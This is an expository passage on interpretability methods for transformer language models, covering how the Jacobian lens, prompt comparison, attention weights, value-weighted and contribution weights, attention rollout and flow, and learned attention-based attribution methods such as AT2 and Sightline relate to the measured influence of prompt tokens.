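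The J-lens is defined in terms of causes and effects, but it does not measure influence between prompt tokens. Its averaging discards which position affected which, and the texts it averages over are unrelated to the prompt under study. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined the Jacobians before averaging and calculated the strength of the effect for each pair of positions. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. The strong effects were mainly those of a position on itself or its near neighbours, and those involving a few positions that affected many later ones or depended on many earlier ones.

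### What the average Jacobian captures

Yan and colleagues use a theorem about normal distributions to justify decoding a whole cell with an average of local responses. If the cells are normally distributed, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the final states from the cell. The J-lens would then be close to the best linear decoder available.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real cells are far from normally distributed, since a few of their numbers are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The average slope can then differ greatly from the slope of the best line. Suppose the remaining layers square a single number $h$, so that the local slope is $2h$. If $h$ follows a normal distribution with mean 1, both slopes are 2. If $h$ is instead 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, the mean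 is still 1 and the average slope 2, but the best line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 100), with a slope of 10. Yan and colleagues allow for such errors. They measured them in Qwen3-8B, found that they shrink towards the output, and suggest that they explain why the J-lens fails in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open another explanation, that early layers don't yet contain much the model could put into words.

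In Ostrow and colleagues' account, the J-lens gives most weight to directions whose effects are large and also consistent. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of its effect under the average Jacobian is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_l v \rVert = a(v) \, \rho_\tau(v) \, \rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect in individual cases. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effects are across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). If a direction raises the score of "Austin" in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, $\rho_c$ is zero and the J-lens does not detect the direction, even if the direction determines the answer in this prompt. None of the factors depends on how much the cells vary along $v$, which fits the finding that the J-lens accounts for little of the variation.

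The states a model produces lie near a curved surface within the space of all possible vectors. *How to track your tangent space* (November 2026) separates the Jacobian's response to changes along that surface from its response to changes that move off it. The researchers expected the first part to explain the J-lens, but much of the J-lens's explanatory power came from the second. The J-lens may therefore depend a good deal on how the model responds to states it would rarely produce by itself.

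### Comparing two prompts

We measure influence with a lens by replacing one token, as in the earlier tests, and subtracting the readings of the two runs cell by cell. All the causal evidence comes from changing the token, and the lens only translates the resulting difference into words.

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, runs both prompts, subtracts one state from the other at the same position and layer, multiplies the difference by the unembedding, and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. If a cell holds (0.5, 1.5) in one run of our earlier example and (1, 0) in the other, the difference scores 3 for "Austin", −1 for "Dallas" and 1 for "Texas". Tuomi leaves out the final normalisation. Omitting it hardly affects the top words when the prompts are well matched.

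Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the ordinary logit lens gave much the same words at "was" for both prompts, such as "not", "made" and "more". Subtracting the "cold" prompt's state from the "hot" prompt's state and applying the lens to the difference gave food words from layer 8 on, including "delicious" and "flavor". Subtracting the other way round gave "grooming" and "Paw". These words suggest how replacing "hot" changes the state two positions later.

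When comparing two prompts, the changed token should come several words into the text, because the first token's vector is about 20 times as long as the others and a difference there outweighs the rest. In Tuomi's test, changing "The" to "the" in one prompt moved the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12. Both prompts should also have the same token at the position we read. Tuomi compared a sentence about someone reading a novel with one about someone watching a lecture, and ended one in "boring" and the other in "dull". At "dull", the endings of the two words dominated the result until the last few layers.

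The comparison also works better if both prompts lead to the same next word. "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" both continue with "is", so at "Japan" that shared prediction cancels out. The remaining words are about places for the first prompt and money for the second, which shows that "capital" has altered the state above "Japan". One token later, at "is", the predictions differ, and the comparison gives names such as "Tokyo" and "yen" instead.

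The replacement can be longer than one token when testing the influence of a whole instruction. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the same passage after two different questions, one asking for the next word and the other for its part of speech. Words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage after the part-of-speech question and at none after the next-word question. Only the question had changed, so it must have caused the difference. The model answered the next-word question with an adjective, so it was using the part of speech in both runs, although the lens showed the label in only one.

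Some researchers, including Brauer and colleagues, subtract an average over many texts instead of a second prompt. This removes words that score high everywhere and makes the reading clearer. But the prompt differs from the average in many ways, so we can't attribute what remains to any one token.

### Changes that the comparison misses

A token can change a cell without changing the logit lens reading. Suppose each cell in the Austin example had a third number, and the unembedding rows for all three words were zero there. Changing that number from 0 to 5 would leave every score the same, but a head in the next layer could still use it to decide which position to read. Real models have directions that barely affect the scores. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes a "dark space" made up of the 5% of directions that affect the unembedding's output least. Earlier work found that the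 first token's state lies almost entirely within it.

The length of the difference vector is therefore worth recording along with the words. A length of zero means the replacement had no effect on that cell, while a long vector with no sensible words means it had an effect that can't be described using the lens. The words are also only a rough guide. When Tuomi made the same comparison in five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the distinction appeared in all five, but their lists of top ten words overlapped by only 8% on average.

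The comparison also doesn't show how the effect travelled. In the hot dog example, a head at "was" might have attended to "hot" directly, or the column above "dog" might have combined the two words first and passed on the result. To narrow this down, Tuomi compared the two runs at every position, separately for each head and feed-forward block, which pointed to a chain of feed-forward and attention steps. Tuomi then used activation patching to confirm the chain, copying a state from one run into the other and measuring what changed.

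## What attention patterns show

Each row of a head's attention pattern shows how much weight the head gives to each position that one token can attend to. These weights limit how strongly a small change at an earlier position can affect the head's output at that token. They don't show what information the head carried over, or whether the model used it.

### Reading one row

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin". One head might have the following weights in the row for "is". The numbers are invented, and very small weights are rounded to zero.

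| Position read by "is" | The | capital | of | the | state | containing | Dallas | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Each row sums to 1, but columns have no fixed total. The column for "Dallas" shows how much each position attends to "Dallas", and its top six entries are zero because the mask prevents earlier positions from attending to it. Weights in different rows are hard to compare because the second position divides its total between two positions, while the thousandth divides it among a thousand.

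A single prompt produces one attention pattern for every head in every layer. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) gives the total as 384 for BERT-Large, an early language model with 24 layers of 16 heads. Its examples from GPT-2 include a head in which each word attends to the word before it, one that spreads its weight almost evenly, and others that pick out verbs or the items in a list. In one head, the weights fell with distance because the queries were nearly the same at every position, so a large weight on a nearby word in that head doesn't show that the word's meaning matters.

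### The direction of a link

When "is" attends to "Dallas", information travels from "Dallas" to "is". A strong link from a later token to an earlier one is easy to misread as evidence that the later token influenced the earlier one.

BertViz, the viewer introduced in Vig's paper, makes this mistake easy to make. It prints the text twice and draws lines from the attending tokens on the left to the tokens they attend to on the right. If we select "is", lines go from it to "The" and "Dallas", as though "is" were sending something to them. In one of Vig's examples, a doctor asks a nurse a question and the next sentence begins with "She". For one GPT-2 head, BertViz draws a strong line from "She" to "nurse", but the information moves from "nurse" to "She", and the cells above "nurse" would be the same if the next sentence began with "He".

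The terminology is also inconsistent. Vig calls the token that attends the "source token", while *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses "source" for the token that the head reads from and "destination" for the token it writes to. In a model with a causal mask, the position of the zeros shows whether the rows or the columns are the attending tokens. If the zeros lie above the diagonal, the rows are the attending tokens, and if they lie below it, the software has swapped rows and columns. In a viewer that draws lines, the attending token is always the end that comes later in the text.

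### How a weight limits influence

Xu and colleagues worked out exactly how a small change at position $j$ affects a head's output at a later position $i$. The query at $i$ depends only on position $i$, so the change can act in just two ways. It can alter the value $v_j$, and so what the head brings in from $j$. It can also alter the key $k_j$, and so how the head divides its attention. With vectors written as columns, the combined effect is

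$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial \hat{x}_j} = \alpha_{ij} \, W_O \left[ W_V + \frac{(v_j - \bar{v}_i)\, q_i^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}} \right]$$

The left side is the Jacobian of the head's update $a_i$ with respect to the normalised state at $j$. In the brackets, $W_V$ gives the effect through the value and the fraction gives the effect through the key. $\bar{v}_i$ is the weighted average of the values that $i$ reads. It appears because extra weight on $j$ means less weight on the other positions, so if $v_j$ equals the average, moving weight to $j$ doesn't change $a_i$.

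The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplies both effects, which gives the routing bound:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial \hat{x}_j} \right\rVert \le \alpha_{ij} \, c_{ij}$$

The factor $c_{ij}$ depends on the head's matrices, the length of the query and the distance between $v_j$ and the average. It varies between positions, so the bound may allow a larger effect for a position with a smaller weight. If $c_{ij}$ were the same for every position, "capital", with its weight of 0.05, could have at most a third of the effect that the bound allows for "Dallas".

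To extend the bound to many layers, Xu and colleagues multiply the limits along each route from $j$ to $i$ and add up the routes, with further factors for normalisation and the feed-forward blocks. They make three assumptions:

- Every layer is differentiable, so that a small change has a well-defined effect.
- Normalisation and the feed-forward blocks treat each position separately.
- Within a layer, positions affect each other only through attention heads.

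Ordinary decoder-only models meet these conditions. If no route connects $j$ to $i$, every product contains a weight of zero, and the first-order influence is exactly zero. The softmax never gives a weight of zero by itself, so exact zeros come from the causal mask or from layers that let each position read only a window of recent tokens. In a model without such windows, every earlier token therefore has some route to "is", and the theorem only sets an upper limit on its effect.

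The last assumption fails in hybrid models. Their recurrent layers keep a running summary that fades as the text goes on, and each token helps set how fast it fades. Xu and colleagues show that a token can erase what the summary held about earlier words even if no later position reads anything from that token. In Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a hybrid they tested, only 4 of the 42 layers use attention.

### Heavy weights without effect and faint weights with one

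A large attention weight on a token doesn't prove that the model used it. If the product of a head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ is zero, the head adds nothing, however much weight it puts on "Dallas". Heads can also cancel each other. In an example adapted from Xu and colleagues, one head puts 0.6 of its weight on "Dallas" and 0.4 on "capital", while another attends only to "Dallas" and subtracts 0.6 times the same "Dallas" vector. Both heads give "Dallas" more weight than "capital", but if the weights depend only on word positions, their combined output contains 0.4 times the "capital" vector and nothing from "Dallas".

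A small weight also doesn't prove that a token has no influence, because the weight depends on which word is in that position. Suppose a head attends strongly to the word "not". In "The food was very good", it gives "very" almost no weight, but if we replace "very" with "not", the weight jumps and the model's prediction may change considerably. Xu and colleagues construct a head whose weight on a token is about two billionths, yet changing that token flips the output. This doesn't contradict the routing bound, because the bound covers only small changes to a state and replacing a word is a large change.

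Such extreme cases may be rare in practice. Xu and colleagues examined 11,746 cases in which the output of Qwen3-8B visibly used a particular part of the prompt. In every case, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 attention heads gave that part an attention weight of 0.01 or more.

### Attention sinks and value-weighted attention

In our example, "The" receives 80% of the weight but doesn't help find the capital of Texas. A token that receives much attention but contributes little is called an attention sink. A head can put its weight on a sink when no other token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues describe tokens that serve as a default or resting position and have small value vectors. For instance, an induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token and copies nothing.

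Value-weighted attention corrects for short vectors. It multiplies each weight by the length of the vector that the head brings in, $\tilde{v}_j = W_O v_j$. Suppose the lengths in our example are 0.1, 2 and 1:

| | The | Dallas | capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Length of the vector | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

"Dallas" now ranks first, with 70% of the total, and the share of "The" falls from 80% to 19%.

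*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure to explain why many heads in BERT give a great deal of weight to the marker that separates two passages, even though earlier researchers had found that changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The paper showed that the marker's vector tends to be short where its weight is large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, while the weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was.

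Multiplying attention weights by vector lengths doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention weights of Qwen3-8B to predict which parts of a prompt the output used, and this correction did not improve the classifier.

### Contribution weights

Value-weighted attention ignores direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone account for it by multiplying the weight, the vector's relative length and its alignment with the update:

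$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \, \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert a_i \rVert} \, \cos(a_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

(This $c_{ij}$ is unrelated to the factor in the routing bound.) The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. These contribution weights also sum to 1, but an individual weight can be negative or greater than 1.

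Suppose that in our example the vectors from "Dallas" and "capital" point the same way and the vector from "The" points the opposite way. The update then has length 0.30 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.27. The contribution weights are 0.30 / 0.27 = 1.11 for "Dallas", 0.19 for "capital" and −0.30 for "The".

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a similar opposition in Llama-3.1-8B. The first token's vectors had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. To test whether this matters, they shrank the first token's value vector in the layers with attention sinks. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose steadily as the vector shrank, which suggests that a sink is more than a place to put unwanted attention.

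The proposed explanation is that a head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, whose vectors add up because they share a direction, and that the attention sink's vector points the opposite way and cancels the sum. A test that shrinks the sink's whole vector shows that the vector matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the opposing direction from that of the rest.

If sinks do oppose the other tokens, more attention to a sink doesn't always shrink the update. In our example, if the weight on "The" rises and the other two weights fall in proportion, the update shrinks to zero when "The" has a weight of about 0.95, then grows in the opposite direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed the same kind of curve in Llama, with the shortest updates at sink weights well below 1.

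For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights. Multiplying by length raised this to 58%, while multiplying by alignment raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%. Contribution weights also did better than the simpler measures when the researchers removed tokens and measured the effect on the model.

A token can contribute a lot to a head's update and still have little influence on it. If a head uses "Dallas" only to find the state, replacing it with "Houston" may bring in much the same vector and change the update little. A token's contribution also leaves out the effect of its key, which helps set the attention scores. If the vectors in our example are the numbers −0.1, 2 and 1, their weighted average is 0.27. Raising the score of "The" by 0.01 changes the update by about 0.80 × (−0.1 − 0.27) ×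 0.01 = −0.0030. The same rise for "Dallas" changes it by about 0.15 × (2 − 0.27) × 0.01 = 0.0026. "The" therefore has slightly more effect through its score than "Dallas" does, although its value-weighted attention is much lower.

### Tracing attention through many layers

When a head in layer 20 puts a weight of 0.15 on the column above "Dallas", it may be picking up information that earlier layers moved there from "capital", so the 0.15 can't be read as a weight on the word "Dallas" itself.

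In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with each input word's influence on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation between the attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in later layers.

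Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input words. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link. It averages the heads in each layer and gives half the total to the residual stream, which carries a position's own state upwards:

$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} \bar{\alpha}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

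Here $\bar{\alpha}^{(l)}$ is the average attention pattern in layer $l$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s final state that rollout assigns to input token $j$.

In a two-layer example, "Dallas" attends to "capital" with weight 0.4 and to itself with weight 0.6 in layer 1, while "is" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "is" attends to "Dallas" with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2. Rollout halves these weights and adds 0.5 to each token's weight on itself to account for the residual stream. The weight from "Dallas" to "capital" becomes 0.2, and the weight from "is" to "Dallas" becomes 0.4. Rollout then multiplies the two and attributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of the final state at "is" to "capital", although "is" never attends to "capital" directly. It attributes 0.32 to "Dallas" and 0.60 to "is" itself.

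Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from one point to another. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow between "is" and "capital" is 0.2. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so their flows can't simply be added.

In the verb model's last layer, the effect of replacing words had a correlation of 0.71 with rollout, 0.70 with flow and 0.29 with raw attention. Rollout and flow did much worse on a small version of BERT trained to classify sentence sentiment. Abnar and Zuidema compared them with a gradient-based measure of importance instead, and no correlation was above 0.14.

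Flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that rollout takes on the order of $dn^2$ steps and flow $d^2n^4$. Here $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of tokens. For 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 30 million steps for rollout and $10^{15}$ for flow. *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow as too computationally intensive for large language models.

### What rollout and flow leave out

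Both methods use only attention weights and a fixed share for the residual stream. Rollout represents the residual (or "skip") connections with an identity matrix, although Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust*, write that it ignores them. But it always gives these connections a share of one half. If a state has length 10 and the attention update has length 0.27, the update changes the state by less than 3%, yet rollout attributes half the result to attention.

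Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward blocks as the other omissions. Without the values, neither method can detect that a sink contributes little or that two tokens' contributions cancel. Averaging the heads also hides differences between them. If one head attends only to "Dallas" and adds a long vector, while another attends only to "The" and adds almost nothing, averaging their attention weights gives each word 0.5.

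Feed-forward blocks don't move information between positions, but they can amplify what came from one token and suppress what came from another. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) estimated each token's contribution before and after these blocks in BERT and GPT-2. In both models, the blocks changed which tokens contributed most. They often strengthened links between parts of the same word or expression, though the residual connections and normalisation around them partly undid the change.

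Another problem with rollout is that all the rows of $R$ can become nearly identical in deep models, so the choice of reading position hardly matters. Biccari and colleagues use a standard result about such matrix products to show when this happens. In their models, which predict a person's age from blood measurements, the rows grew more alike with depth.

Those models have no causal mask. With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of $R$ is a 1 followed by zeros. If the rows of $R$ converge, they must converge to this first row, which assigns everything to the first token. Attention sinks speed this up. If every position gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in every layer, each layer reduces the other tokens' total share to 60% of what it was. After ten layers, $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, is left, and rollout attributes more than 99% of "is" to "The".

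Abnar and Zuidema anticipated a bias towards early tokens in models with a mask and recommended correcting for how many positions each token can read. *AtMan* applied rollout to a generative model that takes images and text. Much of the attention accumulated on the last two patches of the image, which the paper suggests might also be due to the mask.

For some questions, links within a single layer may be enough. Xu and colleagues estimate that when they removed part of Qwen3-8B's prompt, a median of 71% of the effect came through direct attention from the output positions to that part. Adding routes with one intermediate stop did not make their predictions more accurate.

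### What the head moved, and why it attended

An attention pattern doesn't show what information a head moved. Elhage and colleagues explain that where a head reads is determined separately from what it reads and writes. The weight of 0.15 on "Dallas" would be the same whether the head copied "Texas", "a city" or "a word beginning with D". To find out what it copied, we need to decode the head's update or change the word and compare the results.

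The pattern also doesn't show why the head attended to that position. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued it with "Sally". At the second "Aunt", certain heads attend to "Sally" and copy the name. These heads find "Sally" partly because heads in earlier layers have already marked the column above it as following "Aunt". The weight on "Sally" therefore also depends on the first "Aunt", but that row of the pattern doesn't show this dependence.

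To explain such links, Kamath and colleagues split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are interpretable components of the states at the two positions. One feature at "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. They removed this feature only from the keys of a small set of heads, so the values those heads could copy did not change. Haiku then stopped answering "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt instead.

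## How well attention predicts measured influence

Researchers can test whether attention weights predict influence by removing the words that receive the most attention and checking whether the output changes more than when they remove other words. Raw weights often do badly on such tests. They do better when corrected for the vectors that the heads bring in, or when training identifies which heads to rely on. But removing a word can also understate its influence, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the attention weights are wrong.

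### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested networks that classify texts, answer questions and compare sentences. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with large attention weights should also matter by other measures, and moving attention to different words should change the prediction.

Neither held consistently. The first test compared each word's attention weight with the change in the output when only that word was deleted, using Kendall's rank correlation (1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated). The correlation averaged about 0.3 for IMDb film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for posts from two sports newsgroups.

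In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the words the same and changed the attention weights. One negative review included the phrase "what a waste of time", and the network attended strongly to "waste". They found other weights that put more attention on "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. For many other texts, an automatic search found very different weights that changed the classifier's output by at most 0.01. The main exception was a set of hospital records in which a few words indicate diabetes. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

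Two different sets of attention weights can give the same result. These networks compute a state for each word, average the states using the attention weights, and classify the average. Suppose the states at "waste" and "was" are both −4 because each includes information from the surrounding words. The average is then −4 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but disputed the second. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights inserted by hand may be ones that no trained network would produce. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs a single number, so many different sets of attention weights can give the same output, especially if the search is run separately for each review. They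 also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest gives every word the same attention weight. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The network hardly needed attention for this task, so changing the attention weights could reveal little. Another test trains the network from eight random starting points to see how much its attention varies with the starting point alone.

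For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On IMDb, its attention differed from the first network's by 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score was as good. The last test passed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with weights from a second network trained to attend differently, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter still advised caution about treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction.

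Much of this dispute is about whether the attention weights are unique, which is a separate question from whether a word has influence. Deleting a word tests its influence directly, and both sides accept that attention weights correlated only weakly with the results of that test.

The results don't transfer directly to current language models. Most of the networks were bidirectional LSTMs, which pass a running summary through the text in both directions. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that such classifiers have a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers. In a transformer, one head's pattern is only a small part of the computation.

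One finding probably carries over to transformers. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a component that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspect that attention is misleading when the states it weights already mix information from many words. Transformer states do this from the first attention step onwards, which would fit Abnar and Zuidema's measurement of a drop in correlation after the first layer.

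### Removing vectors from four language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran removal tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They compared four ways of ranking tokens: by raw attention, by value-weighted attention, by value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's update, and by the size of the contribution weight, which also accounts for direction.

For each head, they scored a token by the average attention weight it receives from its own position and all later ones. In each layer, they then set the value vectors with the highest scores to zero and let the change carry through to later layers. They also did the same with the lowest-scoring vectors. If the ranking is good, perplexity should rise sharply in the first test and change little in the second. The texts were school maths problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens.

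Raw attention gave the worst ranking and contribution weights the best. Value-weighted attention came third, and dividing by the length of the update improved it slightly. Accounting for direction gave the largest gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also measured accuracy on exam questions, yes/no questions and pronoun puzzles while removing the lowest-ranked vectors. They could remove more vectors before accuracy fell when they ranked them by contribution weights.

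This test suits contribution weights particularly well because it deletes the vector that a head would have brought in, and a contribution weight measures how much that vector adds to the update. The word stays in the prompt, its key still receives attention, and its information may survive in vectors at other positions. The ranking might therefore differ if the test removed whole words.

The result also depends on how attention sinks are handled. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average but accounts for only 14% of the contribution. In their main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected sinks from removal, counting as a sink any token whose cosine similarity with the start-of-text marker was above 0.95. Without this protection, the sinks were removed first under the attention ranking, and the models collapsed immediately. The sinks ranked lower by contribution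 weight, and performance declined more gradually.

The researchers count this collapse as a failure of attention because sinks carry little meaning. In a removal test, though, a measure does well if it picks vectors that matter, and the models clearly depend on their sinks. A better reason to discount sinks is that they seem to do much the same job whatever the prompt says, so their importance does little to explain why the model answered "Austin". Protecting the sinks makes sense for that question, but the published ranking then applies only to the remaining tokens.

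### Learning which heads to rely on

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed Attribution with Attention (AT2), which doesn't average the heads but learns how much each one's attention says about influence. It divides the input into sources, which can be single tokens or whole sentences, and gives source $s$ the score

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh} \, m_{lh}(s)$$

Here $m_{lh}(s)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $l$ to source $s$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. Each head has one learned coefficient $\theta_{lh}$, shared across all prompts.

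Suppose a model has two heads, and training gives them coefficients of 2 and 0.1:

| | Head A | Head B | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| capital | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The plain average ranks "capital" first, but AT2 ranks "Dallas" first because head A's attention predicted the effect of removing a source much better in the training examples.

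The researchers fitted the coefficients using ablations, which are runs with some sources missing. They ran the model 32 times on each training example, each time giving every source a 50% chance of being blocked from attention in all layers and heads. They recorded how likely the model was to produce its original answer and adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked this probability. With 2,000 examples, this takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model.

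The scores were judged by two metrics. The top-*k* drop is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when the *k* highest-scoring sources are removed. If removing one source lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. The linear datamodeling score also takes lower-ranked sources into account. It is computed by removing many random sets of sources, adding up the scores of the remaining sources each time, and taking the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities of the answer.

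Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested summaries and answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. For the first measure, they used the five highest-scoring sources. They also traced answers by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model back to its written reasoning. AT2 did better than both plain averaging and gradients. It roughly matched methods that fit new scores to each example, but those methods need at least 32 extra runs per example to do as well. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

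Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, a text about an American football game mentions field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and the task is to identify the shortest. A head in layer 19 attended to the three distances, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average gave its highest score to a word with no obvious connection to the question, whereas AT2 picked out words related to the answer.

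AT2 shows that a transformer's attention weights contain much information about influence. But AT2 used ablations to learn how to interpret those weights, and someone looking only at an attention pattern doesn't have that information. AT2 also adds up the sources' separate effects, so it can't represent two sources that matter only in combination. And a model may attend to words that support a likely answer that it didn't give. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both.

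### Sightline's test on prompts from real programs

Programs often build prompts by filling in the placeholders in a template such as "Answer {question} using {document}". Xu and colleagues tested whether attention can show which placeholders affected a model's output. They collected templates from open-source projects and had a language model propose a plausible value for each placeholder. The test set has 19,672 placeholder-output pairs from four models and 2,103 groups of related repositories not used in training.

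Unlike ablation, their standard counts a placeholder as used if the output visibly reflects it, for example by copying it or including a decision that depends on it. Three language models from different companies labelled each pair and received each other's reasons, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Between 12% and 14% of the placeholders were labelled unused.

The Sightline method records three numbers for each attention head: the average attention that the output gives to the placeholder, the highest attention at any one output position, and the placeholder's share of the attention to the prompt. The logarithms of these numbers, 3,456 for Qwen3-8B, are the inputs to a logistic regression trained on labelled examples. The coefficients can be negative, so more attention from a particular head can count as evidence against use of the placeholder.

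The researchers compared Sightline with seven other methods. Three remove or replace text, three use attention, and one, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), measures the output's sensitivity to small changes. The table shows some of the scores. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for used and unused placeholders, as a percentage. A method that labeled every placeholder as used would score about 47.

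| | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Replacing the placeholder's value | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| Removing the placeholder | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| AT2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| GIF, over 32 output tokens | 59.6 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 67.8 |
| Hidden-state probe | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 71.5 |

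AT2 is at a disadvantage here because it was trained to predict the effects of removal, which this test doesn't score. It reached 75.8 to 81.0 when trained on Sightline's labels instead. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the logarithms, which make differences between small weights count. Averaging the heads within each layer, instead of keeping them separate, lowered Sightline's score by 6.6 to 13.7 points.

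To check Sightline without relying on the labels, the researchers planted a unique name, word, number or web address in a placeholder. Sightline marked the placeholder as used in all 476 cases where the planted text appeared word for word in the output, although copying is the easiest kind of use to detect.

Sightline can also limit how often it misses a used placeholder. To allow a miss rate of 1% with 1,000 groups of repositories, it draws one used placeholder from each group, sorts them by score, and takes the tenth-lowest score as its threshold. If a new program resembles those in the sample, a used placeholder from it has at most about a 1% chance of falling below the threshold. With this setting, Sightline ruled out 44% to 66% of the unused placeholders, depending on the model, while the best competing method ruled out 22% to 38%. The guarantee holds on average over programs, but not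 for any single prompt.

### When removal and gradients understate influence

In these tests, removal sometimes failed to detect a placeholder whose content plainly appeared in the output. One reason is duplication. If a prompt gives a customer's name twice, the model can take it from either place, so removing either copy alone may change nothing. The test would then give both copies a score of zero, although the output depends on the name.

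Xu and colleagues tested this by adding copies of a value to prompts, along with an unrelated piece of text. They measured how often a method scored the original value above the unrelated text, where 50% is guessing. Removal was right 93% to 97% of the time without copies, but only 54% to 69% of the time with two extra copies, while Sightline stayed at 99% or above. But the output shows only that the model used the value, not which copy it read. Removing one copy correctly tests whether that copy was necessary, but we should remove all the copies together to find out whether the content mattered.

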